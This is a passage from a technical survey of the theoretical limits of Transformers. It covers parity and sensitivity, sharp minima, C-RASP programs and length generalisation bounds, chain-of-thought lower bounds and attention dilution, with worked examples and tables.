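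The third theorem gives a two-layer solution for the walker, however many cells there are. Once the walker has touched a wall, its position depends only on which wall it touched last and its moves since then. In the example, the walker starts in cell 2, last touches a wall in cell 4 after six moves, then moves left twice and ends in cell 2. One layer adds up moves and the other finds the latest contact with a wall. This solution needs max-pooling, which selects the largest of several values and isn't part of a standard Transformer. Without it, the network needs either a much wider MLP or one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of cells.

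### Why five objects are harder than four

For up to four objects, the group of all permutations is solvable. Three objects need only a parity bit and a counter that wraps around after three steps, and four objects need two more parity bits. With five objects, the parity bit can still be separated out, but the 60 even permutations form the group A5, which can't be broken up further and isn't a counter.

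The fourth theorem shows that no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate non-solvable automata like this one at every length, unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal. The theorem assumes that the network's width grows at most polynomially with T and that its numbers have O(log T) bits.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using threshold gates, which test whether enough of their inputs are ones. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve using gates with only a few inputs each. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

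A fixed-depth Transformer within these limits can solve only problems in TC0. Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If such a Transformer could compose them at every length, all of NC1 would lie in TC0.

The smallest automaton that isn't solvable has five states, although Liu and colleagues put the number at 60. Their figure is the number of elements in A5, and an automaton needs that many states to record the full arrangement of five cups under even permutations. An automaton that follows just one of the cups has five states, one for each place the cup can be, and its inputs still generate A5. Fewer than five states aren't enough, because the group of permutations of four objects is solvable. The theorem therefore already applies to following one cup among five.

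The theorem is consistent with the successful training runs on permutations of five objects at length 100, because seven rounds of pairwise composition cover 128 steps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, though, a network with a fixed number of layers must fail at some greater length, however it is trained. The theorem doesn't explain why the language models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on permutations lost accuracy so close to their training length.

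### Limits on attention and ways around them

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Two layers were enough for four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training didn't find the solution. The search could be very hard even for small automata. With five states and two input symbols, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible transition rules, and training has to identify the right one from the data.

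The difference between what a Transformer can represent and what it learns is clearest for parity. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proves that, under two simplified models of attention, no Transformer can compute parity at every length.

In the hard-attention model, each head attends to exactly one position. Hahn showed that fixing some input bits can draw all the heads' attention to those bits, so that the output depends on only a few of the unfixed bits. Parity depends on every unfixed bit, so the network must get some strings wrong.

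The other model uses ordinary weighted averages but limits how much the network can magnify small differences. Changing one bit out of n then changes the output by an amount of order 1/n. In a string of 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes the proportion of ones by only 0.001, but the network has to switch its answer between odd and even.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that this second limit is too broad, because it also suggests that Transformers should struggle to report the first bit of a long string, a task they learn easily. Real Transformers can avoid the limit through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and can magnify tiny differences.

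Later researchers designed Transformers that do compute parity. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built one with two layers and a positional encoding that depends on the total length of the string. Other constructions followed, but they used nonstandard features, such as hard attention or layer normalisation without the small constant that prevents division by zero.

A 2026 four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga avoids all of these features. It concentrates attention on the position whose number equals the number of ones, rather than storing a remainder for every count. If a string contains seven ones, attention falls on position 7, whose encoding marks it as odd. Three layers are enough if ones make up a small enough share of the string. For other strings, an extra layer splits the string into interleaved parts with few ones in each, and the network computes the parity of each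 part and combines the results.

The positional encoding contains the tenth power of each position, which is already 10²⁰ at position 100. The construction proves that standard attention can represent parity at every length, but training may never find such a solution. Chiang and Cholak had already found that their two-layer solution could not be learned in practice, because a small change to one parameter greatly increased the loss.

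### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of bits that would each change the function's output if flipped on their own. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of a given length. For parity, flipping any bit changes the output, so the average sensitivity is n for strings of n bits.

Majority, the task of saying whether a string has more ones than zeros, also depends on every bit, but flipping one bit changes the answer only if the string is close to a tie. Among strings of 101 bits, about 16% have 50 or 51 ones. In each of these, flipping any one of 51 bits reverses the majority, so the average sensitivity over all strings is about 8.

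| Task | Average sensitivity at 101 bits | At 10,001 bits | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 10,001 | n |
| Majority | 8 | 80 | About 0.8√n |
| Report the first bit | 1 | 1 | None |

This difference explains why parity needs at least two layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer Transformer grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, even if its numbers have unlimited precision. One layer is enough for majority but not for parity. Their limit applies to a single network used at every length, and the one-layer solution for parity from 2022 avoids it by widening the MLP as the strings get longer.

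### Sharp minima

A Transformer with more layers can represent parity, but Hahn and Rofin prove that the solution becomes fragile on long strings. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss, a measure of the network's error. A minimum is sharp if a slight change to the weights makes the loss much larger.

Their proof starts from the problem that one bit in a long string has very little effect on an average. To compensate, the network needs large weights or strong magnification by layer normalisation. Let s_n be the average sensitivity at length n, B a measure of the magnification, C a quantity that grows with the size of the weights, and H the number of attention heads. Then

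C × mean(B²) ≥ s_n / √(n log n) − H/n

For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. For majority it doesn't grow, so longer strings don't require larger weights or a larger average magnification.

The main theorem concerns what happens when someone shifts the weights in a random direction by a total distance ρ. Let R(ρ, n) be the mean squared change in the output over all strings of n bits. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, then

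lim_{ρ→0} liminf_{n→∞} R(ρ, n) ≥ liminf_{n→∞} s_n / n − L exp(−Ω(d))

Here L is the number of layers and d is the length of the network's vectors. The last term becomes very small in a wide network. For parity, s_n / n is always 1, so the shift in the weights, however small, changes the output by close to 1 or more on a long enough string. For comparison, a network that ignored its input and always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of 1. For majority, s_n / n approaches zero, so the theorem doesn't require a sharp minimum.

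The theorem has several conditions:

- The vectors must be more than 12 times as long as the number of layers, as they are in typical models. Llama 7B has vectors of length 4,096 and 32 layers.
- The network gives a single output between −1 and 1, and the average covers all bit strings equally.
- Every position can attend to every other. GPT models don't meet this condition, because their positions attend only to themselves and earlier ones.
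- The random shift leaves the positional encodings alone.

The result concerns the limit of very long strings, so it doesn't give a length at which learning should fail. It also describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes. A network may therefore still learn parity on short strings, as the networks trained on 40 and 100 bits did. Those networks used the GPT-2 design, which the proof doesn't cover.

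To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The minima for parity became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. The minima for three other functions (majority, the first bit, and the average of the bits) were orders of magnitude less sharp, and their sharpness changed little with length. In networks learning parity on 25 bits, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss dropped to zero.

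The theory also helps explain which rule a network learns when several fit its training data. Highly sensitive functions occupy a small part of the space of possible weights, and training tends to find flatter minima. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled by random functions, and then had them label the rest. The networks learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones, especially with fewer training examples.

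This is one reason to expect a Transformer to prefer a rule that depends on fewer parts of its input, as many statistical shortcuts do. But a random function has no pattern to discover, so the experiment can't show that this preference caused any particular shortcut. A preference for low sensitivity will also help when the intended rule has low sensitivity.

### Why writing out steps helps

If a network writes the parity after every bit, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove more generally that when a Transformer simulates a finite automaton this way, the sensitivity of each written step stays bounded. The loss minima for parity with written steps remained flat at lengths around 300. Fixed-depth Transformers can represent parity without a scratchpad, so bounded sensitivity explains the scratchpad's benefit better than a limit on representation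 does.

The written steps must also carry enough information. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hard-attention Transformer needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to the length of the string to compute parity. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary attention, but the paper's experiments with trained Transformers on up to 500 bits suggest a similar limit. The networks succeeded when they wrote every running parity, or every second or third one, but failed when they left out more. Writing meaningless dots instead of the parities helped much less, even with far more dots than input bits.

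In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) try to turn the connection between sharpness and learning into a guarantee on test error. Any function of a bit string is a weighted sum of parities, each over a subset of the bits. The function's degree is the size of the largest subset, and its sparsity is the number of subsets in the sum. Full parity over T bits has sparsity 1 but degree T, while the parity of the previous answer and the next bit has degree only 2.

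They build a Transformer for functions of this kind and show that the sharpness of its solution is at most of order ωD³, where ω is the sparsity and D is the degree. They then assume that training finds a solution that fits all the examples and whose sharpness and weights are no larger than those of their own solution. Under this assumption, they derive an upper limit on the error for new strings. For parity, they report that this limit grows linearly with length if the network writes out its steps and exponentially if it doesn't.

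These are upper limits on the error, so an exponentially growing limit doesn't show that the actual error grows as fast. The linear claim treats some terms in the formula's exponent as constant, although they depend on length. The limit applies to new strings of the same length as the training strings, so it doesn't cover length generalisation.

The fully proven version is also very loose. For one set of functions of 20 bits, with degree 2 and sparsity 10, it gives a useful limit only with about 2 billion training examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of possible 20-bit strings. Replacing one term with a measured estimate reduces the number of examples needed to 8,192.

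The experiments support the general trend. With 8,192 training examples, the difference between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the degree, and more steeply at higher sparsity. The trained networks also had smaller weights and flatter minima than the hand-built ones, by about two orders of magnitude, so the assumption was reasonable for these functions. But training worked only up to degree 5, far below the degree of parity on a long string.

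### Which failures the theory explains

Sensitivity and depth set different limits. Amiri and colleagues show that sensitivity grows in proportion to input length for the middle digits of a product and the median of a list of numbers, even though both tasks are in TC0. Among tasks that a finite automaton can decide, sensitivity grows this way only for those outside AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates alone. The flip-flop and the walker are in AC0.

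| Task | Is a fixed number of layers enough? | Does sensitivity grow in proportion to length? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Yes | Yes |
| Permutations of five objects | No, unless TC0 = NC1 | Yes |
| Middle digits of a product | Yes, with enough precision | Yes |
| Addition | Yes | No |
| Flip-flop | Yes | No |
| Walker between two walls | Yes | No |

Depth therefore can't explain the failures on parity, but sensitivity helps explain why parity is hard to learn on long strings and why running parities help. Sensitivity doesn't explain why accuracy fell at a fixed length of 40 when the strings contained unusually many or few ones, because the theorem's average weights all strings equally and such strings are rare. The count-then-look-up account explains this failure better because it predicts which strings the network gets wrong.

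In multiplication, the middle digits of the product are hard to learn, which is consistent with their high sensitivity to the input digits. Amiri and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small Transformers on 12-digit binary numbers. But putting spaces between the digits greatly improved accuracy on four-digit decimal numbers, even though it didn't change how sensitive the product is to those digits. High sensitivity therefore makes multiplication harder to learn, but not impossible at this size.

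Neither depth nor sensitivity explains the flip-flop errors. Two layers are enough for the task, and sensitivity is low because usually only the latest write and the few instructions after it affect the answer. The errors occurred when the mix of instructions changed but the length stayed the same, so limits that apply only as strings get longer do little to explain them.

The same is true of the failures on binary successor. Each digit of the answer depends on the matching input digit and on whether all the digits to its right are ones, so changing one input digit rarely affects it. The failures came from a rule that worked for nearly all the training numbers, and BERT's failures on deduction problems likewise depended on the training examples. To explain such failures, a theory would have to include the training data as well as the task and the architecture.

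## Theory of which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Hahn and Rofin's theorem helps explain why parity is hard to learn on long strings, but it doesn't predict which other tasks a network trained on short inputs will also solve on long ones. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed an answer called the RASP-L conjecture. RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a Transformer, and RASP-L is a version that restricts how programs can use positions. According to the conjecture, Transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a single short RASP-L program solves at every length.

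Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that only experiments supported this conjecture. RASP-L also had no complete definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program. They replaced RASP-L with a precisely defined language and proved that tasks with a program in that language carry over to longer inputs, at least for an idealised learner.

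### An idealised learner

For each context size n, the learner chooses a new Transformer to reproduce a target function. It sees the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. Among the Transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The chosen Transformer generalises if it is also correct on inputs of length n/2 to n.

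The complexity score adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the precision of the calculations, several measures of the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends only on position. For one attention head in one layer, this penalty is

Σ_j |p₁ᵀ Kᵀ Q p_j|²

Here p_j is the positional encoding of position j, K and Q are the matrices that compute keys and queries, and the sum runs over all positions in the context. Short inputs never contain two positions that are far apart, so training on them can't correct an accidental tendency for one to attend to the other. The penalty discourages such tendencies.

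The theory covers Transformers that use learned position vectors or no position vectors, and that carry out the same computation wherever the input begins in the context.

Because the learner picks a different Transformer for each n, Huang and colleagues needed a single object to describe the whole sequence. Their Limit Transformer has a fixed width and precision but accepts inputs of any length. It adds a term φ(j, i) to each attention score, which depends only on the two positions. It exists only for use in proofs, and nobody trains or runs one. The guarantee requires two restrictions on it:

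- Its positional encodings must be periodic, which means that they repeat after a fixed number of positions.
- The term φ must be local, which means that it depends only on the distance between the positions and is zero beyond a fixed distance.

A Limit Transformer of this kind can tell odd positions from even ones and attend to the previous token, but it can't pick out the token exactly halfway back.

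If such a Limit Transformer computes the target function, there is some length N₀ beyond which every Transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs that fit in its context. This is because the complexity score then stays bounded as n grows, and only finitely many algorithms have a score below the bound. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite length, so once the training data include all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

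The guarantee holds for any ratio of test length to training length, not just two, provided the training length keeps growing. Huang and colleagues also prove that if no such Limit Transformer computes the function, the learner keeps failing for some choice of training and test lengths, though the test inputs may have to be much more than twice as long as the training inputs.

### Programs that count

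One way to show that a suitable Limit Transformer exists is to write a program in C-RASP, where the C stands for counting. Each step of a program computes a number or a true-or-false value at every position i. A step can check which symbol is at i or count the positions up to i where an earlier step was true. It can also add, subtract or compare counts, or combine true-or-false values. An extended version of C-RASP can also look back a fixed distance and check the remainder when i is divided by a fixed number.

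The program for majority has three steps:

ones(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1

zeros(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0

answer(i) = true if ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)

The value of the last step at the last position is the program's answer. In this version, a tie counts as true. On the string 01100, the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
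| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer | false | true | true | true | false |

A Transformer can do the same by using equal attention weights to compute the proportions of ones and zeros, which its MLP then compares. The comparison works the same way for 5 symbols as for 5,000, so the network doesn't need a separate table entry for each count.

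Parity has no C-RASP program. For programs without positional operations, this can be shown using strings that contain only 1s. A comparison such as 2 × ones(i) ≥ 7 is false for up to three 1s and true from four onwards. A more complicated comparison may switch between true and false several times as 1s are added, but it eventually stops changing. From then on, the number of positions where it is true either grows by one with each added 1 or stays the same, so comparisons based on such counts eventually stop changing too. The program therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of 1s, but the parity changes with every added 1.

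Positional operations would solve this special case, because a string of 1s has odd parity exactly when its last position is odd. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues pad every 1 with zeros on both sides. They choose the amount of padding so that every 1 falls at the same point in the program's cycles and the program cannot look back from one 1 to another. The positional operations then give no information about the number of 1s. A parity program would have to tell odd from even by counting alone, which the first part of the proof shows is impossible.

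### Predictions and experiments

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary Transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. An answer counted as correct only if every output symbol was right. The table shows which of eight tasks have a C-RASP program:

| Task | Without positional operations | With positional operations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of a string of bits | Yes | Yes |
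| Most common of 26 letters | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting different numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of three interleaved bit strings | None found | Yes |
| Copying without repeated symbols | No | Yes |
| Copying with repeated symbols | No | No |
| Binary addition | No | No |
| Parity | No | No |

The first column should predict success for networks with no positional encoding, and the second for networks with learned position vectors. The results matched these predictions.

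The team also tested 17 sets of strings that finite automata can recognise, taken from a 2020 benchmark. They found programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. The networks generalised to longer strings only on the 13 with programs. Older measures of complexity predicted the results less well. For example, the networks succeeded on a task with a dot-depth of 12 but failed on one with a dot-depth of 2.

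The team chose the training settings partly by testing at lengths up to 100, so the networks had some help in generalising beyond their training range. The successes may therefore somewhat overstate how well the networks generalise, but the failures are more convincing because they happened despite this help.

One of the four failures is on a simplified flip-flop task. Each string consists of the letters a, b and e, where a and b write two different values and e means "ignore". The model must say whether the last write was b. Counting the writes is not enough, because *ab* and *ba* have the same counts but different answers. Looking back a fixed distance fails when enough e's follow the last write.

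To rule out all other programs, Huang and colleagues show that a program for this task could also detect two b's with only e's between them. They combine this with a 2008 theorem by Krebs to show that no C-RASP program can do the task. Veitsman and colleagues show that a C-RASP program can find the first occurrence of a symbol by checking that there were no earlier ones.

This gives a reason for the flip-flop failures that neither depth nor sensitivity provides. The prediction is about longer strings, but it also helps explain the errors on Liu and colleagues' sparse strings, where the last write was often unusually far back. It explains the errors on their dense strings less well.

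In the proof for copying with repeated symbols, Alice reads the first half of the input and Bob reads the second. If a Limit Transformer meets the two restrictions, its attention divides the positions in Alice's half into a fixed number of groups. Alice then only has to send Bob the size of each group and the sum of its values, which takes at most C × log N bits for N symbols, where C is a constant.

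But Bob needs N bits of information to copy N random bits. If C were 100, Alice could send about 1,000 bits for a string of 1,000 symbols but only about 2,000 for a string of a million. So for any value of C, a long enough string can't be copied.

The same argument rules out addition and multiplication, because adding 0 to a number or multiplying it by 1 means copying it. Addition is easy by the standards of depth and sensitivity, so this obstacle is separate from both. Copying is easier when no symbol repeats, because an induction head then has only one earlier occurrence to follow.

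### From the idealised learner to gradient descent

Unlike the idealised learner, real training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and may not find the simplest solution. It also uses only a sample of the possible short inputs and doesn't use the complexity score. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect to the penalty on position-based attention, because they keep most of this attention close to zero in wide networks.

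The theorem also gives no value for N₀, so it can't be used to determine whether training on 50 symbols is enough. It doesn't prove that Transformers must fail on longer inputs for every task without a C-RASP program either, because it is unknown whether Limit Transformers can compute functions that C-RASP can't express. The main evidence for real networks is therefore how well the predictions matched the experiments, and the proof offers an explanation for that match.

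### Computing a sufficient training length

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study whether anyone could calculate the missing N₀, the length that training inputs need to reach. They use an exact learner, a model that Chen, Ma and Li introduced in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. The learner starts with an upper limit c on the size of the target's program and uses it to calculate a length N. It then receives the correct answer for every string of up to N symbols and searches all programs of size up to c for one that matches those answers.

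To be sure of finding the right program, the learner needs N to be large enough that any two programs with different behaviour disagree on some string of length N or less. The smallest such N is called the length complexity.

The length of string needed to distinguish two programs can be very large even when the programs are simple. For example, "at least 1,000 ones" and "at least 1,001 ones" agree on every string shorter than 1,000 symbols. Writing the number 1,000 in a program takes only 10 binary digits, and each extra digit roughly doubles the length of string needed to distinguish two such programs.

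Chen and colleagues found formulas for a sufficient length for programs with only one level of counting, and for some programs that also count the results of earlier counts. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for all programs with two levels of counting.

The proof turns a system of equations such as x + y = z and x × y = z into a C-RASP program. The program accepts some string if and only if the equations have a whole-number solution, which the string represents by how often each letter occurs. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length, it could check every string up to that length and determine whether the equations had a solution. Mathematicians already know that no algorithm can determine this for all such systems of equations.

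A sufficient length still exists for each program size, but it grows faster than any computable function. The result also applies to Transformers with two or more layers, if the precision of their attention can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Yang and colleagues did find a computable limit for a smaller language, C-RASP₊, whose programs can't subtract one count from another. This language matches the abilities of Transformers whose precision is fixed everywhere. The limit is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long.

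This restriction seems realistic because real computers use fixed precision. But it excludes the majority task, which requires comparing two counts of any size, even though trained networks handled majority well at the lengths tested. A fixed-precision network can compute majority up to a given length, so the restriction matters only for long enough inputs.

### What the bounds mean in practice

Yang and colleagues argue that their exact learner has ideal conditions, because it sees every short string and fits them all perfectly. They conclude that if length generalisation is hard even then, it should be harder still for gradient descent with limited data. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes most of the same researchers, are more cautious in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. They note that the result seems to conflict with experiments in which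 Transformers generalise rather quickly.

The two findings are compatible because the exact learner has to rule out every wrong program up to a given size, while a trained network only has to find the right one. That may happen much sooner if training favours simple rules. The worst case therefore poorly predicts how a network will do on a particular task. For example, on the majority task, the formula for programs with one level of counting gives a length that grows only with the square of the largest constant.

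Zetzsche and colleagues also note that parity has a C-RASP program if strings contain at most k ones, because the program can list the even counts up to k. Transformers should therefore generalise on this task, but in experiments they fail even when k is only 50.

To explain this, they estimate how many training examples are enough. Their learner receives only strings with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times", instead of every string up to a given length. This lowers the estimate from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. For a program of size 5, ignoring constants, the estimate falls from about 4 billion examples to 32.

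The known program for bounded parity grows with k, so the estimate for this task is exponential in k. A program that checks whether there are more than k ones only has to store the number k, so its estimate grows only as a power of k. In the team's experiments, Transformers generalised much better on this task than on bounded parity.

This explanation fits well with the parity networks that appeared to look up the count of ones in a table. However, the estimates are upper limits, so exponentially many examples are enough for bounded parity, but a network may need fewer.

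### A few long examples or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies a more realistic learner that sees only a random sample of strings. A "teacher" Transformer provides the correct outputs, and a "student" Transformer must reproduce them on N random strings of up to K symbols. Both have fixed precision and no positional encodings.

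Henry and colleagues consider two ways to choose the student. The first is to pick any Transformer of a given size that fits the whole sample. The second is to try random weights until some fit, which favours functions that many different weights can produce. They use the second method as a rough model of gradient descent.

They first prove that if teacher and student agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. The proof uses the fact that a Transformer of this type behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. The automaton that compares teacher and student can therefore change state only a limited number of times, so if the two disagree on any string, they also disagree on one with at most C symbols.

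Random strings usually have to be longer than C to reveal a disagreement, because many symbols don't move the automaton forward. With an alphabet of s symbols, each new symbol has a chance of at least 1/s of doing so. Henry and colleagues show that the student's error rate on strings of any length from K upwards is, with high probability, at most

ρB / (N × a(K))

Here a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with a 1/s chance. B depends mainly on the size of the two networks, and ρ is s/(s − 1).

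Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and C is 10. The table shows how the number of examples needed for the same guarantee changes with their length. The numbers are relative to what very long examples would require, and the last column multiplies them by K:

| Length K | a(K) | Relative number of examples | Relative number of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
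| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the total amount of text about 300-fold, but doubling it again to 40 increases it slightly. Below 10 symbols, the formula gives no guarantee, however many examples there are. For some tasks, Henry and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error that depends on N and a(K) in the same way, so the trade-off isn't just due to a loose estimate. They report that their experiments, including tests on strings five times as long as the training strings, support the predictions.

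C could be enormous for a real model, because it is the smaller of two values, one that grows exponentially with attention head size and one that grows rapidly with vocabulary size. The results are therefore more useful for showing how length and number of examples trade off than for choosing a training length. The guarantee also applies to random strings, so a network could satisfy it and still fail on unusual strings, as the parity and flip-flop networks did.

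### Chains of thought over a fixed alphabet

With a chain of thought, a Transformer can in principle run any algorithm. Earlier researchers proved this by showing that it can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and rewrites symbols on an endless tape. But these proofs show only that suitable weights exist. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) studies what a Transformer can learn to do on chains longer than those it was trained on.

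They adapt Huang and colleagues' idealised learner to predict the next token of a chain of thought. The learner sees every correct beginning of a chain, up to a total length of n including the question. Once n is large enough, it must also predict every next token correctly on longer chains, up to a chosen test length.

A chain of thought makes a C-RASP solution to parity possible. The program writes E (even) and O (odd) in turn until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input, and the last letter is the answer. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes E, O, E, O, so the parity is odd. At each step, the program only has to compare two counts and check the previous letter.

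Kraus and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no task with a C-RASP chain of thought over a fixed alphabet is in TC0. A chain of thought lets Transformers represent solutions to problems outside TC0, but not if they must also be guaranteed to generalise to longer chains. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this guarantee is therefore impossible for composing permutations of five objects. Trained models may still solve slightly longer problems, because generalisation may fail only when the test chains are far longer than those in training.

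To escape this limit, they let the vocabulary grow with the problem. Imitating a Turing machine requires two operations that C-RASP can't express, copying with repeated symbols and finding the latest value written to a cell of the tape. Kraus and colleagues deal with each in a different way:

- Every cell gets its own unique token, called a signpost, so the model can find a cell by its name even if many cells contain the same symbol.
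- The chain of thought records each change of value, such as "0 to 1", rather than just the new value. The model can then work out the current value by counting changes.

For example, if a cell starts at 0 and changes to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again, the record contains "0 to 1" twice and "1 to 0" once. There is one more change to 1 than to 0, so the current value must be 1, and the model doesn't have to find the latest entry. If the record contained only the new values, the sequences "1, 0, 1" and "1, 1, 0" would have the same counts even though their latest values differ.

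Kraus and colleagues prove that, with both changes, the idealised learner can imitate any Turing machine on longer inputs, using a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. The proof uses an extension of C-RASP that can check whether two signposts match without being given every signpost in advance.

They also tried these formats on real Transformers. When networks were trained from scratch on parity, permutations and logical formulas, their chains of thought didn't carry over to longer problems, but signposts and records of changes improved the results. Prompts based on the same ideas helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

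A deployed model has a fixed vocabulary, so it would eventually run out of single-token signposts. It could build signposts from several tokens, but they would then share tokens, and the proof relies on every cell having its own token.

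## Theory of how errors grow with length

A Transformer can learn the right rule and still fail on long inputs, because small imperfections can have much larger effects as inputs get longer. Attention can spread over so many tokens that the relevant one loses its influence, and rare errors in single steps can add up over a long calculation.

### How attention becomes diluted

Suppose an attention head has to copy information from one relevant token among n distractors. The relevant token's score is higher than every distractor's by the same gap, μ. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the relevant token's weight is

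e^μ / (e^μ + n) = 1 / (1 + n e^(−μ))

With a fixed gap, this weight falls towards zero as n grows. The weight stays constant only if the gap increases by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) every time n doubles.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the scores in Gemma 2B, an open model, while it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The difference between the highest and lowest scores in an attention head averaged 5.69 and was at most 14.78. The table shows the relevant token's weight in the best case, where it has the highest score and every distractor has the lowest:

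| Distractors | Gap of 5.69 | Gap of 14.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 72% |

Veličković and colleagues prove that every token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the scores stay within fixed limits. They also prove that the scores do so in an ordinary Transformer whose inputs come from a finite set. A positional encoding that grows without limit, like the one in the 2026 parity construction, doesn't meet this condition.

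The proof doesn't establish the length at which dilution starts to cause errors. One head in the larger Gemma 7B had a gap of 32.74, enough to keep nearly all its weight on one token among a billion. The limit comes from softmax rather than from attention in general. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies a replacement called α-entmax, which can give distractors a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them need not reduce the relevant token's weight.

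### When dilution causes errors

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a single attention head learned to copy the token a fixed distance back, training on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With a rotary positional encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, accuracy fell gradually from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48. With learned position vectors, accuracy fell to about 7% as soon as sequences were longer than those in training, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

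The rotary head's weight on the right token roughly followed the dilution formula. Singh and colleagues' fitted curve puts that weight at only about 54% at 48 tokens, yet the head was still right 83% of the time. A head's weight on the right token can therefore fall substantially before the head makes many mistakes.

Dilution also occurs at a much larger scale. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model to pick out the document that answers a question from a collection of 256. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the model chose the right document 95.8% of the time when given 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time when given 10,000, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew.

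Gollapudi and colleagues raised accuracy with 10,000 documents to as much as 20.0% by increasing attention scores with the logarithm of the collection's size and limiting how many documents some layers could attend to. This is good evidence that dilution caused part of the failure. But accuracy also fell from 95.5% to 20.2% for a conventional retriever, which compares the question with each document separately. Larger collections contain more documents that look right, so most of the drop would probably have happened without dilution.

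### Soft and hard attention in the flip-flop task

Liu and colleagues derive a similar limit in their paper on the flip-flop task, in which a network has to recall the last bit written. They assume that the vectors entering attention have length at most 1. If σ is the most that the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector, every score lies between −σ and σ. The largest weight that any of T tokens can receive is then

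1 / (1 + (T − 1) e^(−2σ))

This is the dilution formula with a gap of 2σ.

They also point out that diluted attention doesn't have to change the answer. A network can give "ignore" tokens values that contribute nothing to the average, and layer normalisation can then restore the weakened signal from the writes, so that only the number of writes matters.

The dense test strings contained about 115 writes on average, compared with 26 in training strings of the same length. Dilution could therefore help explain the errors on the dense strings. It explains the errors on sparse strings less well, because those contained only three or four writes on average.

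Liu and colleagues trained the network to focus its attention by penalising spread-out attention. This reduced the errors about tenfold but didn't eliminate them, which suggests that dilution isn't their only cause.

Hard attention, which puts all the weight on the token with the highest score, can fail for a different reason. Liu and colleagues analyse a network with one layer, one head and a positional encoding that increases in proportion to position. The score that position i gives position j then includes a term w × i × j, where w depends on the learned weights. They prove that the network can handle every length only if w is exactly zero:

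- If w is positive, a string with one write at the start and nothing but ignores after it eventually causes an error. The last token's score grows with the square of the length, while the write's score grows only in proportion to the length.
- If w is negative, a string with one write at the start and another just before the end causes an error, because the recent write's score eventually falls below the old one's.

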